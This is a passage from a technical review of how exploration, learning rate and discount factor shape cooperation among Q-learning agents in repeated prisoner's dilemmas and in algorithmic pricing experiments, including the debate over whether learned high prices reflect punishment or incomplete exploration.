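Without exploration, every start that meets the conditions leads to WSLS in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. For agents that explore, Bertrand and colleagues prove only that, if ε and α are small enough, the agents reach either WSLS or lose-shift with high probability, also within a time proportional to 1/α. Lose-shift agents cooperate in only half of their rounds, and the theorem does not show that agents keep either strategy after reaching it.

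The proof treats trembles as small disturbances to the path without exploration. One update can move a value by at most α(T − S)/(1 − δ), which is 0.5 in the running example, so a few trembles leave the path intact if α is small. At ε = 0.01, the chance that neither agent trembles during the 31 rounds in the table is 73%. The proof uses a much cruder bound on this chance, which for 31 rounds is informative only if the tremble probability is below about 2 in 10 billion. The proof shows that suitable rates exist, but a designer can't use it to choose them.

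Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their proofs. Two agents with separate tables and different starting values will rarely switch to cooperating in the same round. The one that switches first cooperates with a defector, earns S, and may learn a lower value for cooperating after DD than for defecting. Bertrand and colleagues point out that separate learners still cooperate most of the time in Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, but the self-play proofs don't explain why.

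### Why cooperation disappeared at ε = 0.2

Bertrand and colleagues ran simulations to see how far cooperation extends beyond the proofs. They ran 100 for each of several combinations of α and ε, with optimistic starting values and 2,000 rounds per run. Cooperation was more likely when α and ε were smaller. No run cooperated at ε = 0.2 in their convention, which is 0.4 in the uniform one. They attribute this to WSLS no longer being an equilibrium at that exploration rate.

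Their payoffs don't support that explanation. They set the payoffs with a single number g = 1.8, which makes T = 2 + g = 3.8, R = 2g = 3.6, P = 2 and S = g = 1.8. With their discount factor of 0.6, the WSLS gap after CC is

−0.2 + 0.6 × (1 − 2e)(1.6 − 3.6e)

where e is the tremble probability, the number they call ε. At e = 0.2 the gap is 0.117, so WSLS is still an equilibrium, and it remains one up to about 0.255. The last line of their own derivation can't settle the matter, because it ends in + g where the payoff table requires g − 2. As printed, it would make WSLS an equilibrium at every ε they allow.

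A better candidate explanation is that WSLS had become less stable than AD. With these payoffs, the AD gap is 0.2 at every ε, and the WSLS gap falls below that at e = 1/6 (about 0.167).

| e (their ε) | Uniform ε | WSLS gap | AD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 0.167 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.255 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.20 |

At e = 0.2, WSLS would be hard to sustain. With α = 0.1, which Bertrand and colleagues use in their other simulations of the Q-table, one random defection by the partner lowers the value of cooperating after CC by 0.19, which is more than the gap. The partner makes such a defection in one of every five rounds when its Q-values favor cooperation.

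This result comes from a calculation, not from rerunning the experiment. Meylahn and Schäfer tested the gap comparison on separate learners over very long runs, and agents that share a table for 2,000 rounds may behave differently. A direct test would be to start agents at the WSLS values with e between 0.17 and 0.25 and time how long they stay there. The difference matters when the equilibrium condition is used as a safety margin, because cooperation in this game may become hard to keep at two thirds of the highest exploration rate the condition allows.

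### How α, ε and δ work together

Two larger sets of simulations used separate learners. Schaefer tried every combination of α and ε from 0.01 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01, each with 1,500 combinations of payoffs and δ, and ran 100 games for each resulting setting, or 15 million games in total.

In Schaefer's boundary formula, the required pull towards cooperation is proportional to K(α) × ε, where α is the learning rate and ε is the exploration rate. The fitted factor K(α) rises from about 31 at α = 0.01 to about 1,400 at α = 0.10, so this tenfold increase in α makes the requirement about 46 times stricter, compared with 10 times for a tenfold increase in ε. Over this range, a designer whose agents fail to cooperate may gain more by lowering the learning rate than by lowering the exploration rate, although the agents would learn more slowly.

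For the running example at δ = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the formula gives a boundary near ε = 0.13, while Meylahn and Schäfer's comparison gives 0.075. The values differ partly because Schaefer's boundary marks where cooperative strategies start to appear, not where they take up most of the time.

In Schaefer's main simulations, the learners' high starting values equaled the value of permanent mutual cooperation, which would be 4 in the running example. Lower starting values, equal to the value of permanent mutual defection (1 in the example), made cooperation less common but left the boundary in place. The learners with higher starting values also better predicted how often people cooperate in laboratory versions of the game.

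Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, held ε at 0.01 and varied α and δ over nearly their whole range. Their payoffs were T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, and the agents' Q-values started near zero. The first part of each run used ε = 0.1 before the rate dropped to 0.01. They averaged cooperation over 50 runs per setting and examined four settings in detail:

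| α | δ | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Played WSLS and nearly always cooperated |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Moved between CC and DD, with some exploitation |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Nearly always defected |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Mostly defected, with frequent returns to CC |

At α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, cooperation was about to break down. Agents often responded to defection by cooperating, and their partners took advantage of this. Ding and colleagues suggest that such tolerance could serve as an early warning of the breakdown.

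They also derived limits for the region of high cooperation. The lower limit on δ is the value at which punishing a defection and tolerating it are worth the same to the injured agent. Their printed formula gives 0.48 but contains a sign error; solving their condition correctly gives 0.57. WSLS is an equilibrium in this game from δ = 0.20 upwards and has a larger gap than AD from 0.41. So here too, the agents needed a considerably higher δ to cooperate reliably than the equilibrium condition requires.

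The upper limit on α is 0.51 at δ = 0.9, close to where cooperation declined in the simulations, but the argument for the limit is less convincing than this match. The limit comes from working out whether an agent that has been exploiting a tolerant partner returns to cooperation after the partner happens to defect once. A larger α gives each experience more weight, so the exploiter should return to cooperation above the limit rather than below it. Taken alone, the argument implies that fast learners recover more easily, the opposite of what the simulations show.

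Ding and colleagues then switched exploration off after 200 million rounds and compared cooperation before and after, at different levels of temptation to defect. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, exploration raised cooperation when the temptation was small and lowered it when the temptation was larger. It made little difference at α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, or at α = 0.9 and δ = 0.5. Once the random moves stop, each pair stays in one repeating pattern, such as constant CC, constant DD or alternation between them, so whether exploration helped depends on which patterns the pairs get stuck in without it.

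Barfuss and Meylahn credited sampling noise with promoting cooperation, and they found that too much exploration prevents it. Their findings are compatible with the results above, although the paper reporting those results contrasts the two and describes Barfuss and Meylahn as finding that exploration always promotes cooperation.

The results for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 are the hardest to explain by equilibria. At such a low δ, neither WSLS nor GT is an equilibrium, which leaves only AD. The agents mostly defected, as expected, but they returned to mutual cooperation far more often than two agents who had settled on AD would by accident.

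## Agents without memory: cooperation that lasts because learning is slow

Two agents without memory cannot react to each other's moves, so cooperating and defecting differ only in their current payoff. In the running example, defecting is worth 0.2 more at every ε. A high δ can reverse that difference for memory-one agents, but not here, because defecting brings no future punishment.

Mutual cooperation is therefore never an equilibrium for two such agents, yet in simulations they often cooperate, sometimes for most of a run. They do so because they are slow to learn that defection brings a higher reward.

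### An out-of-date value for defection

Q-learning changes only the value of the action just taken. Suppose two agents with δ = 0.8 and α = 0.1 have cooperated long enough that each values cooperation at 4. A random defection on a cooperating partner gives an estimate of 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, which is higher than 4. But if the agent's earlier experience of defecting came from mutual defection, its stored value for defecting is near 1, and each random defection moves that value only a tenth of the way to 4.2. The value passes 4 after 27 such defections. At ε = 0.1, an agent defects on a cooperating partner about once in 21 rounds, so cooperation would last about 570 rounds.

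Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues, in *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game*, derived the formula behind this count. The number of random defections must exceed

ln[(1 − δ)(T − R) / ((1 − δ)T + δR − P)] / ln(1 − α)

| δ | Random defections needed (α = 0.1) | Rounds of cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | about 290 |
| 0.8 | 27 | about 570 |
| 0.99 | 55 | about 1,160 |

The partner can end cooperation slightly earlier. At δ = 0.8, once an agent has made 24 random defections, its values for cooperating and defecting are so close that a single defection by the partner makes defecting the higher-valued action.

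To test the formula, Moriyama and colleagues ran 100 pairs for 1,000 rounds each, with payoffs of 5, 4.1, 1 and 0, α = 0.25, δ = 0 and ε = 0.1. The formula predicted that a spell of cooperation would last 86 rounds on average, and the measured average was 73. An earlier estimate from the same line of work, which assumed that any accidental defection ended the spell, gave only 9. The formula overestimates the length because agents often return to cooperating before the value of defecting has fallen all the way, so fewer random defections are needed to end the next spell. It also ignores the partner's earlier defections, which lower the value of cooperating. This matters little at δ = 0 and α = 0.25, where each round of cooperation reverses a quarter of that drop. In the running example each round reverses only 2%, so the estimate of 570 rounds is probably too high.

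These pairs cooperated with each other in 11% of rounds, compared with the 0.25% expected if both agents had always preferred defection. Each spell of cooperation began when both agents happened to cooperate in the same round. With these settings, that one round must raise the value of cooperating from about 0 to above 1, which at a learning rate of α = 0.25 requires a mutual-cooperation payoff R above 4. The textbook payoff of R = 3 is too low, so results from one version of the prisoner's dilemma may not apply to another.

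### Two values that fall together

When one agent starts to prefer defection, the outcome depends on how highly its partner values defecting. Suppose agent 1's value for defecting has just reached 4.01. Agent 2 has also been exploring, and its value for defecting is 3.95. Neither agent makes any more random moves.

| Round | Moves (agent 1 first) | Agent 1's values afterwards (C, D) | Agent 2's values afterwards (C, D) |
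|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4.00, 4.01 | 4.00, 3.95 |
| 1 | DC | 4.00, 4.03 | 3.92, 3.95 |
| 2 | DD | 4.00, 3.97 | 3.92, 3.89 |
| 3 | CC | 4.00, 3.97 | 3.92, 3.89 |

The two agents cooperate again in round 3 because their values for defecting both fell in round 2. Their values for cooperating didn't change in round 2, since neither agent cooperated. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents make the same moves after a slip, so a record of play that looks like punishment followed by forgiveness isn't evidence that the agents can punish or forgive.

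Suppose agent 2 had never tried defecting during the cooperative spell, so its value for defecting is still 1. Agent 1 can then exploit it for 69 rounds, until agent 2's value for cooperating has dropped from 4 to below 1. Agent 2 then switches to defection, which earns it at least 0.2 per round. That is enough to keep its value for defecting at 1 or above, so it never switches back, and agent 1 eventually gives up on cooperation too.

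Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call the link between the two agents' values "spontaneous coupling". They analyse it with a continuous-time approximation, in which α shrinks towards zero and random moves average out. They assume that both agents start with the same values, because the full system can behave chaotically. On the scale used here, their games have T = 1, S = 0 and P = 1 − R, so the running example is their game with R = 0.8.

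Under these assumptions, cooperation can persist only if

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

where c is the cost of cooperating and b the benefit to the other player. With c = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the limit is 0.5. Below it, some starting values lead to permanent defection, and others lead to a state in which the agents keep switching but prefer cooperation most of the time. Their formula gives these shares for the running example:

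| ε | Share of time the agents prefer cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 82% |
| 0.5 or more | 0% |

δ doesn't appear in the limit or affect the shares, because in this approximation it only rescales the values. In simulations at ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, starting from high values, Banchio and Mantegazza found that agents settled on defection only in games where cooperation brought a small benefit. The formula covers two agents with equal exploration rates. For unequal rates, *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) relies on simulation.

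The earlier *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) found cooperation at very small α without requiring equal starting values. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the two agents averaged about 2.75 and 2.45 per round, compared with 1 for mutual defection. Their values followed an irregular cycle. Both agents cooperated until one began to defect, which lowered both of the other agent's values. Play then alternated between mutual cooperation and exploitation until the exploited agent also started defecting, and soon afterwards both returned to cooperating.

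The cycle doesn't stop at mutual defection because, while both agents defect, each updates its value for defecting in nearly every round and its value for cooperating only rarely. The value for defecting therefore falls faster and soon drops below the value for cooperating. Defection becomes permanent only if the values are already too low for this to happen. In the running example at δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, that threshold is 1.26 by Wunder and colleagues' formula. With trembles included, mutual cooperation is worth 3.8 and mutual defection 1.2, so the values would have to fall almost to 1.2.

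Wunder and colleagues also found that the time spent cooperating in each cycle grows in proportion to 1/ε. They concluded that agents that avoid permanent defection cooperate almost all the time as ε approaches zero.

### Why vanishing exploration can also mean permanent defection

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same limit. In the August 2026 version, they prove that only the Nash outcome is stochastically stable in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, where the Nash outcome is mutual defection. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run share of the time stays above zero as a constant exploration rate approaches zero.

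The proof works by counting the mistakes needed to move a pair of agents between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Without exploration, both states can last forever. When exploration is rare, a series of mistakes, each made by one agent and separated by long waits, is enough to move the pair from cooperation to defection. To return to cooperation, both agents must make a mistake in the same round.

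In the running example at δ = 0.8, agents settled in mutual defection value defecting at 1.0 and cooperating at 0.8. An agent that cooperates alone by accident gets nothing, and its new estimate for cooperating is 0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8, the same as before. If both cooperate by accident in the same round, the new estimate is 1.6, which raises the value of cooperating to 0.88. Three such rounds would make cooperation the preferred action, provided that accidents by one agent alone didn't pull the value back down in between. The frequency of these lone accidents is proportional to ε, and the frequency of joint accidents is proportional to ε². As ε shrinks, joint accidents therefore become rarer relative to lone ones, and the pair spends a growing share of its time defecting.

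The two conclusions differ because the papers take the limits in a different order. Wunder and colleagues, like Banchio and Mantegazza, make α tiny first, so each small change in a value averages over many random moves, and agents that start equal stay equal. Xu and Zhao hold α fixed, so every random move changes one agent's values but not the other's. Eventually, one agent exploits the other for a long time and both end up defecting. Because a real learner has a fixed α, Xu and Zhao's limit is more relevant when ε is very small. Neither result gives the amount of cooperation at larger values such as ε = 0.1.

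Xu and Zhao therefore also simulated the prisoner's dilemma, using the same family of games as Banchio and Mantegazza. They recorded how often agents preferred cooperation in the last fifth of each run.

| Change | Held fixed | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 | α = 0.05, δ = 0.99 | Fell in games with R up to 0.8, and now appeared only from about R = 0.8 upwards |
| δ from 0.99 to 0.01 | α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 | Fell substantially in games with R up to 0.8 |
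| α from 0.05 to 0.005 | δ = 0.99, ε = 0.00001 | Appeared only from about R = 0.9 upwards |

All three results contradict the continuous-time theory, which predicts more cooperation at lower ε, no effect of δ, and a better match as α shrinks. The running example, with R = 0.8, is right at the boundary.

Each run lasted 500/(αε) rounds, so the runs at ε = 0.1 had 100,000 rounds and those at ε = 0.00001 had a billion. An agent explored about 10,000 times in either case, but at the lower rate it waited longer between random moves, which gave the values time to settle after each one. The first row therefore doesn't mean that exploring less destroys cooperation faster. In a test of 100,000 rounds at ε = 0.00001, an agent would explore about once, and a pair that began by cooperating would almost certainly still be cooperating at the end.

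The third row also shows the opposite of the memory-one experiments, where a lower learning rate usually helped cooperation. At α = 0.005, Xu and Zhao saw pairs reach permanent defection even in a game where defecting on a cooperator paid only 7% more than cooperating.

### How a high discount factor delays the collapse

To measure the time until collapse, Xu and Zhao mostly used a pricing game in which two sellers choose among 100 prices and the cheaper seller serves the whole market. They set ε to 10⁻¹⁰ and sped up the simulation by computing each stretch between random moves in one step. They counted time in units of 1/ε rounds, the average wait before a given agent explores again.

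They then fitted a simple model in which each exploratory move takes the pair one step closer to the Nash outcome, takes it one step further away, or leaves it where it is. The time to reach the Nash outcome is roughly proportional to the pair's distance from it if steps towards it are more likely than steps away, but grows exponentially with that distance if steps away are more likely.

A higher δ delays collapse in two ways. It lowers α(1 − δ), the rate at which repeated play of one action corrects its value, so collapse takes more steps. It also raises αδ, which increases the chance of a step away from collapse faster than the chance of a step closer. The time to collapse therefore grows faster than exponentially in δ. With the fitted coefficients and α = 0.1, the model gives about 2,700 units at δ = 0.5, 20 million at 0.8 and roughly 10¹⁸ at 0.9. The last figure is far too large to confirm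 by simulation, but nobody would see such a pair collapse in practice.

Steps away from the Nash outcome come from exploring unprofitable actions. Every new estimate includes δ times the agent's best stored value, whichever action it just tried, so trying a bad action can raise that action's value. In the running example, an agent might value defecting at 2.0 and cooperating at 1.2 while its partner defects. If it cooperates by accident, it gets a payoff of 0, but the new estimate is 0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6, so the value of cooperating goes up. At δ = 0 the estimate would be 0, and the same mistake could never raise the value.

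In the pricing game, random low prices gain value in this way. A seller that later undercuts its rival with one of these prices earns less than the price's stored value, and both sellers drift back to higher prices. Xu and Zhao checked this explanation by restricting exploration. When both sellers explored all prices, average times to collapse reached 6 billion units, and 7% of the settings didn't finish. When at least one seller explored only profitable prices, or didn't explore, every setting finished, and none took longer than about 140,000 units on average.

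In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator is always profitable, but if the gain is small, trying defection has much the same effect as trying an unprofitable price. At R = 0.8 and α = 0.05, steps towards defection remain more likely than steps away from it even at δ = 0.99, and raising δ delays the collapse of cooperation only modestly. If α is instead 0.15, a high δ makes steps away more likely and the delay grows sharply.

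For agents without memory, a high δ delays the collapse of cooperation but does not make cooperation an equilibrium. A test of fixed length can't be used to distinguish these two effects, because raising δ increases measured cooperation in both cases. A longer test may not help if the collapse is 10¹⁸ time units away.

Changing the update rule is more informative. An agent that knows the payoffs can update both values after every round, using what the other action would have earned against the partner's actual move. Xu and Zhao prove that agents using this rule end up at the Nash outcome even without exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza likewise find that coupling disappears when an agent updates all its values at the same speed. In the running example, an agent that values cooperating at 4 and defecting at 1 still needs 27 updates before it prefers defection, but it now gets one every round,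 so cooperation ends after 27 rounds instead of about 570.

### When the exploration rule favours cooperation

The result that only defection is stochastically stable requires all mistakes to become rare at the same rate, as they do under ε-greedy choice. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) studies a wider range of exploration rules in the limit where agents stop experimenting. In that limit, the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether agents learn to cooperate or defect, and the paper gives the formula.

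According to Xu and Zhao, who extend this approach to positive discount factors, Dolgopolov finds that cooperation can be stochastically stable under Boltzmann exploration. Under that rule, agents try an action less often the further its value is below that of the best action. At δ = 0 in the running example, agents in mutual defection value their two actions at 0.2 and 0, a gap of 0.2. Agents in mutual cooperation may value them at 0.8 and 0.2, a gap of 0.6. As exploration vanishes, two simultaneous mistakes across gaps of 0.2 become more likely than one mistake across a gap of 0.6. With α above 0.25, one such double mistake is enough to start cooperation, so leaving defection can be easier than leaving cooperation. Whether memoryless cooperation is stable in the long run therefore depends on how the agents explore.

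### Agents that update at different times

Coupling also needs both agents to change their moves at about the same time. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, varied the probability that two memoryless pricing agents would reset their prices simultaneously. (They use "asynchronous" for the timing of moves, whereas Xu and Zhao use it for updating only the chosen action's value.) The agents chose among 20 prices with α = 0.1 and a constant ε. They often kept prices above the competitive level when they always moved together, but their profits were close to competitive when their update times were independent.

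Conjeaud and colleagues then switched the agents to independent timing partway through a run. Before the switch, two agents that could charge only a high or a low price, exploring at ε = 0.2, spent 100,000 updates moving in and out of cooperation together. Afterward, their Q-values fell steadily, and they eventually charged the low price most of the time. When one agent returned to the high price, the other was still charging the low one, so the attempt to cooperate failed. Sellers that reprice on their own schedules are therefore much less likely to cooperate by coupling than most simulations suggest.

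The same experiments show how ε can distort a measure of collusion. Conjeaud and colleagues used an index that is 0 when average profits are at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. As ε rose, the index first fell because the agents learned less collusive behaviour. At high ε it rose again because the agents picked high prices at random more often, not because they had learned to collude.

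The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. Suppose the index is 0 at a payoff of P and 1 at a payoff of R. In the running example, two agents that always prefer defection earn 0.2 + 0.3ε per round on average, so their index is ε/2. This is only 0.05 at ε = 0.1 but rises to 0.3 at ε = 0.6, entirely because of random moves. Only the part of a measured index above ε/2 is evidence of learned cooperation.

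## Lowering exploration over time: evidence from pricing experiments

In most experiments on pricing software, the agents begin by choosing at random, and ε then decays towards zero. This prevents accidental punishments later, but the agents keep whatever strategies they hold when exploration fades, including mistakes they had no chance to correct.

### Why pricing is a social dilemma

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. A seller that cuts its price wins some of its rival's customers, but not all. If each charges the best price given the other's, both charge 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92. If these were the only two prices, their demand formula would give a seller the following profits per round:

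| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.92 | R = 0.337 | S = 0.118 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | T = 0.368 | P = 0.223 |

These profits form a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price counts as cooperation. When both sellers charge it, buyers pay 31% more and buy 23% less than at the competitive price.

A firm can gain more by undercutting its rival when it has more prices to choose from. The best reply to a rival charging 1.92 is about 1.66, which earns 0.412. If the rival then charged the competitive price forever, undercutting would be profitable only if the discount factor δ were below 0.39, in line with the threshold of about 40% that Calvano and colleagues give for grim trigger.

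### How many random moves remain

Their sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the last round, so each had 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. The discount factor was 0.95. After t rounds the exploration rate was

ε = e^(−βt)

where β sets the speed of decay. They tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 pairs of sellers for each, and studied α = 0.15 with β = 0.000004 in detail.

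Adding up ε over all later rounds gives about ε/β random choices still to come for each seller.

| Rounds played | ε at β = 0.000004 | Random choices left | ε at β = 0.00001 | Random choices left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 250,000 | 100% | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 67% | 168,000 | 37% | 36,800 |
| 500,000 | 14% | 33,800 | 0.7% | 670 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8% | 4,600 | 0.005% | 5 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.03% | 84 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

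(Calvano and colleagues write that ε is still 14% after 100,000 rounds at β = 0.00001. By their formula it is 37%, and it reaches 14% after 200,000.)

Each run ended once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. At β = 0.00001 and α = 0.125, runs lasted 850,000 rounds on average. In the last 100,000 of those rounds, each seller made about 35 random choices, compared with 1,000 at a constant ε of 0.01. Convergence under a decaying schedule is therefore weak evidence that a strategy would survive continued exploration.

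The speed at which ε decays could also affect which strategy the agents end up with. In the running example at δ = 0.95, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is an equilibrium once ε is below 0.35, and its gap is larger than that of all-defect once ε is below about 0.14. With β = 0.000004, ε falls to 0.14 after roughly 490,000 rounds. Each agent will still make about 35,000 random choices after that, which can help the pair find WSLS. If ε decayed 100 times as fast, each agent would make only about 350, and a pair that was defecting could easily keep defecting. A designer who wants cooperation might therefore lower ε quickly at first, then slowly once it is below such a threshold.

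### What happened after a price cut

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on the same index as Conjeaud and colleagues, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. The index averaged 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.70 and 0.90 across the whole grid of α and β. Exploration had almost ended when they measured profits, so random high prices can't explain these results.

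They then tested whether the sellers punished price cuts. After a pair's prices had settled, they forced one seller to make its most profitable cut for one round, then let both sellers follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its price too, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered that seller's discounted profits by about 3 to 4% on average.

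After a small forced price cut, both sellers set even lower prices in the next round before returning to their earlier prices. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment might cause this further drop, whereas a mechanical drift back to the earlier prices would not.

None of the pairs learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the strategy's poor recovery from random price cuts. The strategies the pairs did learn resemble win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) but recover more slowly. In a simpler market where strategies are easier to interpret, *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) finds that the most successful Q-learners do learn WSLS.

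### The case that high prices are a leftover

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a few agents that used batteries to buy and sell electricity. The agents quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin argued that imperfect exploration could be the cause. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, made the argument precise for memoryless agents in a prisoner's dilemma. If the agents at some point value cooperation above defection, and exploration then falls too fast, they never discover that defecting gives a higher payoff.

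Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, applies this criticism to Calvano and colleagues. Each seller first learns the value of each price while its rival is also experimenting. These estimates can be wrong once the rival stops experimenting, but they persist because the seller has little reason to try the alternatives again. On this account, simultaneous experiments and slow correction produce both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and the punishments do not cause the high prices.

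The exploration schedule makes this plausible. A seller updates a given Q-value purely by chance only if both sellers have randomly chosen the right pair of prices and the seller then randomly picks the right price. The probability is proportional to ε³, so these updates come early, while ε is still high. At β = 0.000004, each Q-value gets about 20 of them, 70% in the first 100,000 rounds. Averaged over these updates, the rival had a 75% chance of choosing its price at random.

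The apparent punishments may also come from the sellers' starting Q-values rather than from learning. Calvano and colleagues set these values to the profits a seller would earn against a rival that chooses all 15 prices equally often. The most profitable price against such a rival is 1.58, so every seller began by preferring 1.58 in every state. In their forced-cut test, the rival's next price averaged between about 1.5 and 1.6 for nearly every settled price and size of cut. A seller that had learned nothing about how to respond to a cut would have charged a similar price.

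### A leftover response can still deter

Even if the response to a price cut is left over from earlier learning, it can make the cut unprofitable. Suppose a pair has settled on its prices after a million rounds at β = 0.000004. Each seller has 4,600 random choices left, so it will try each of the 15 prices about 300 more times while its rival rarely chooses at random. That is plenty for learning what a cut leads to. But the rival tests a different response only if it chooses at random right after the cut, so it will try each alternative only about 0.2 times on average. The sellers can therefore learn accurately that a cut is unprofitable, while hardly ever checking whether the punishment is the best response.

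The strategies that Calvano and colleagues found are consistent with this. At the prices they had settled on, both sellers played exact best replies in about half of the pairs, and a seller lost only 0.2% on average by not playing one. The strategies were very rarely optimal in all 225 states.

In Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, the same team calls collusion "genuine" if punishment sustains the high prices and "spurious" if sellers are merely missing a chance to earn more. Several tests could separate the two:

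| Test | If punishment sustains high prices | If sellers overlook profitable cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sellers' memory | Prices fall | Prices stay high |
| Set δ close to 0 | Prices fall | Prices stay high |
| Force one seller to cut its price | The cut loses money | The cut makes money |
| Let ε decay to zero more slowly | Prices stay high | Prices fall |

The forced-cut results support the punishment explanation, but the memory test is disputed. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that memoryless sellers earned little more than rounding to the nearest available price would explain, whereas Lambin reports that the memoryless version of their experiment also produces prices above the competitive level. Both could be true if the excess is small, so the important question is how large it is.

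In the 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues repeated the test with identical products. Memoryless sellers that explored at random almost always ended at the lowest price above cost, while those that relied on very high starting Q-values instead of random moves kept charging much more. When sellers had memory but δ was near zero, again only those with high starting values kept their prices up. Patient sellers that had explored at random punished forced price cuts, but there was no such punishment in the spurious cases, where sellers without memory or patience had kept prices high.

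However, this is an easy test for the sellers because their products are identical. A seller that slightly undercuts its rival takes the whole market and nearly doubles its profit. In the original market, the best cut from the monopoly price raises profit by only 22%, so a seller is more likely to miss it.

The reply's printed settings are also puzzling. With β = 0.0004, each seller makes only 2,500 random choices. That is plenty for 15 prices without memory, but with memory each Q-value would get only about 0.2 purely random updates on average. The 2020 paper described four such updates as "barely sufficient". Unless the runs with memory used a slower schedule, the sellers explored too little for the results to settle the dispute.

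The results with slower decay also favour punishment as the explanation for high prices. Across the 2020 grid, profits tended to be highest when the learning rate α and the exploration decay rate β were both low, although lowering either too far reduced them. Sellers also played exact best replies more often when they explored more. If prices had been high only because sellers stopped exploring too soon, slower decay should have lowered them.

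Abada and colleagues found the opposite, but they varied the final value of ε. They let ε fall to 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and cooperation was lower when the final value was higher. This doesn't separate the two explanations, because frequent random moves also undermine cooperation that rests on punishment. In their review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) describe the finding as showing that Q-learners with a large enough ε do not collude in Bertrand oligopolies, where firms set prices, but firms chose quantities in the simulations that Abada presented. In the accompanying theory, memoryless agents with a constant ε do not cooperate in the long run, but this result also leaves open what happens to sellers that can punish.

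### How prices depend on the discount factor

If punishment sustains the high prices, lowering the discount factor δ should bring them down. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit index fell from over 0.80 to 0.16 as δ dropped to 0.35. Rounding to available prices could account for about 0.12 of the remaining 0.16. The index began falling while δ was still well above 0.4, so sustaining high prices took a higher δ than the equilibrium condition requires.

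At still lower δ, the index rose slightly, which equilibrium theory can't explain. Calvano and colleagues suggest that δ also changes the effective speed of learning. Once values have settled, new information has a weight of α(1 − δ). At α = 0.15, this is 0.0075 for δ = 0.95 but 0.135 for δ = 0.1, so an impatient seller more quickly forgets what it learned from earlier exploration.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) repeated the sweep in August 2026 with 1,800 runs, using the same α and β and a slightly different set of 15 prices.

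| δ | Runs | Mean collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.65 |

The index barely changes up to δ = 0.5 and then climbs steeply. Sellers as impatient as those at the bottom would not be deterred by punishment, so their index of 0.20 isn't evidence of it. That value is also a smaller departure from competition than it sounds. Profits rise quickly just above the competitive price, so the index reaches 0.20 when both sellers charge only one or two price steps more. The rise of 0.45 is a fairer measure of what patience adds.

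The 0.65 at δ = 0.95 is well below the 0.85 in the original experiment. One reason may be that Eschenbaum and Meylahn stopped every run after a million rounds, when ε was still 1.8%. At that rate, one of the two sellers makes a random change about every 29 rounds, and the pair then needs several rounds to recover. Many pairs had also probably not finished learning, since the original experiment's convergence rule would probably have kept them running for about two million rounds at this decay rate.

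Eschenbaum and Meylahn also tried a different algorithm, Decentralized Q-learning, with five prices. Its mean index rose from −0.03 at δ = 0.1 to 0.56 at δ = 0.9. The effect of δ appears under both algorithms, so it is unlikely to be specific to the original learning rule.

They then examined the strategies by recording, for each pair of prices, which pair the sellers would charge next. This gives a map of every route back to the settled prices. At δ = 0.95, in the runs with an index above 0.8, a single price pair typically lay on the return routes of 223 (counting itself) of the 224 pairs other than the settled one. One would expect such a bottleneck if deviations lead to a punishment before the high price returns. Competitive strategies need no such detour, because sellers can go straight back to the competitive price. However, Eschenbaum and Meylahn caution that a bottleneck can also come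 from arbitrary responses in states the sellers rarely visited, which is the possibility Lambin raises.

### What happens when exploration ends

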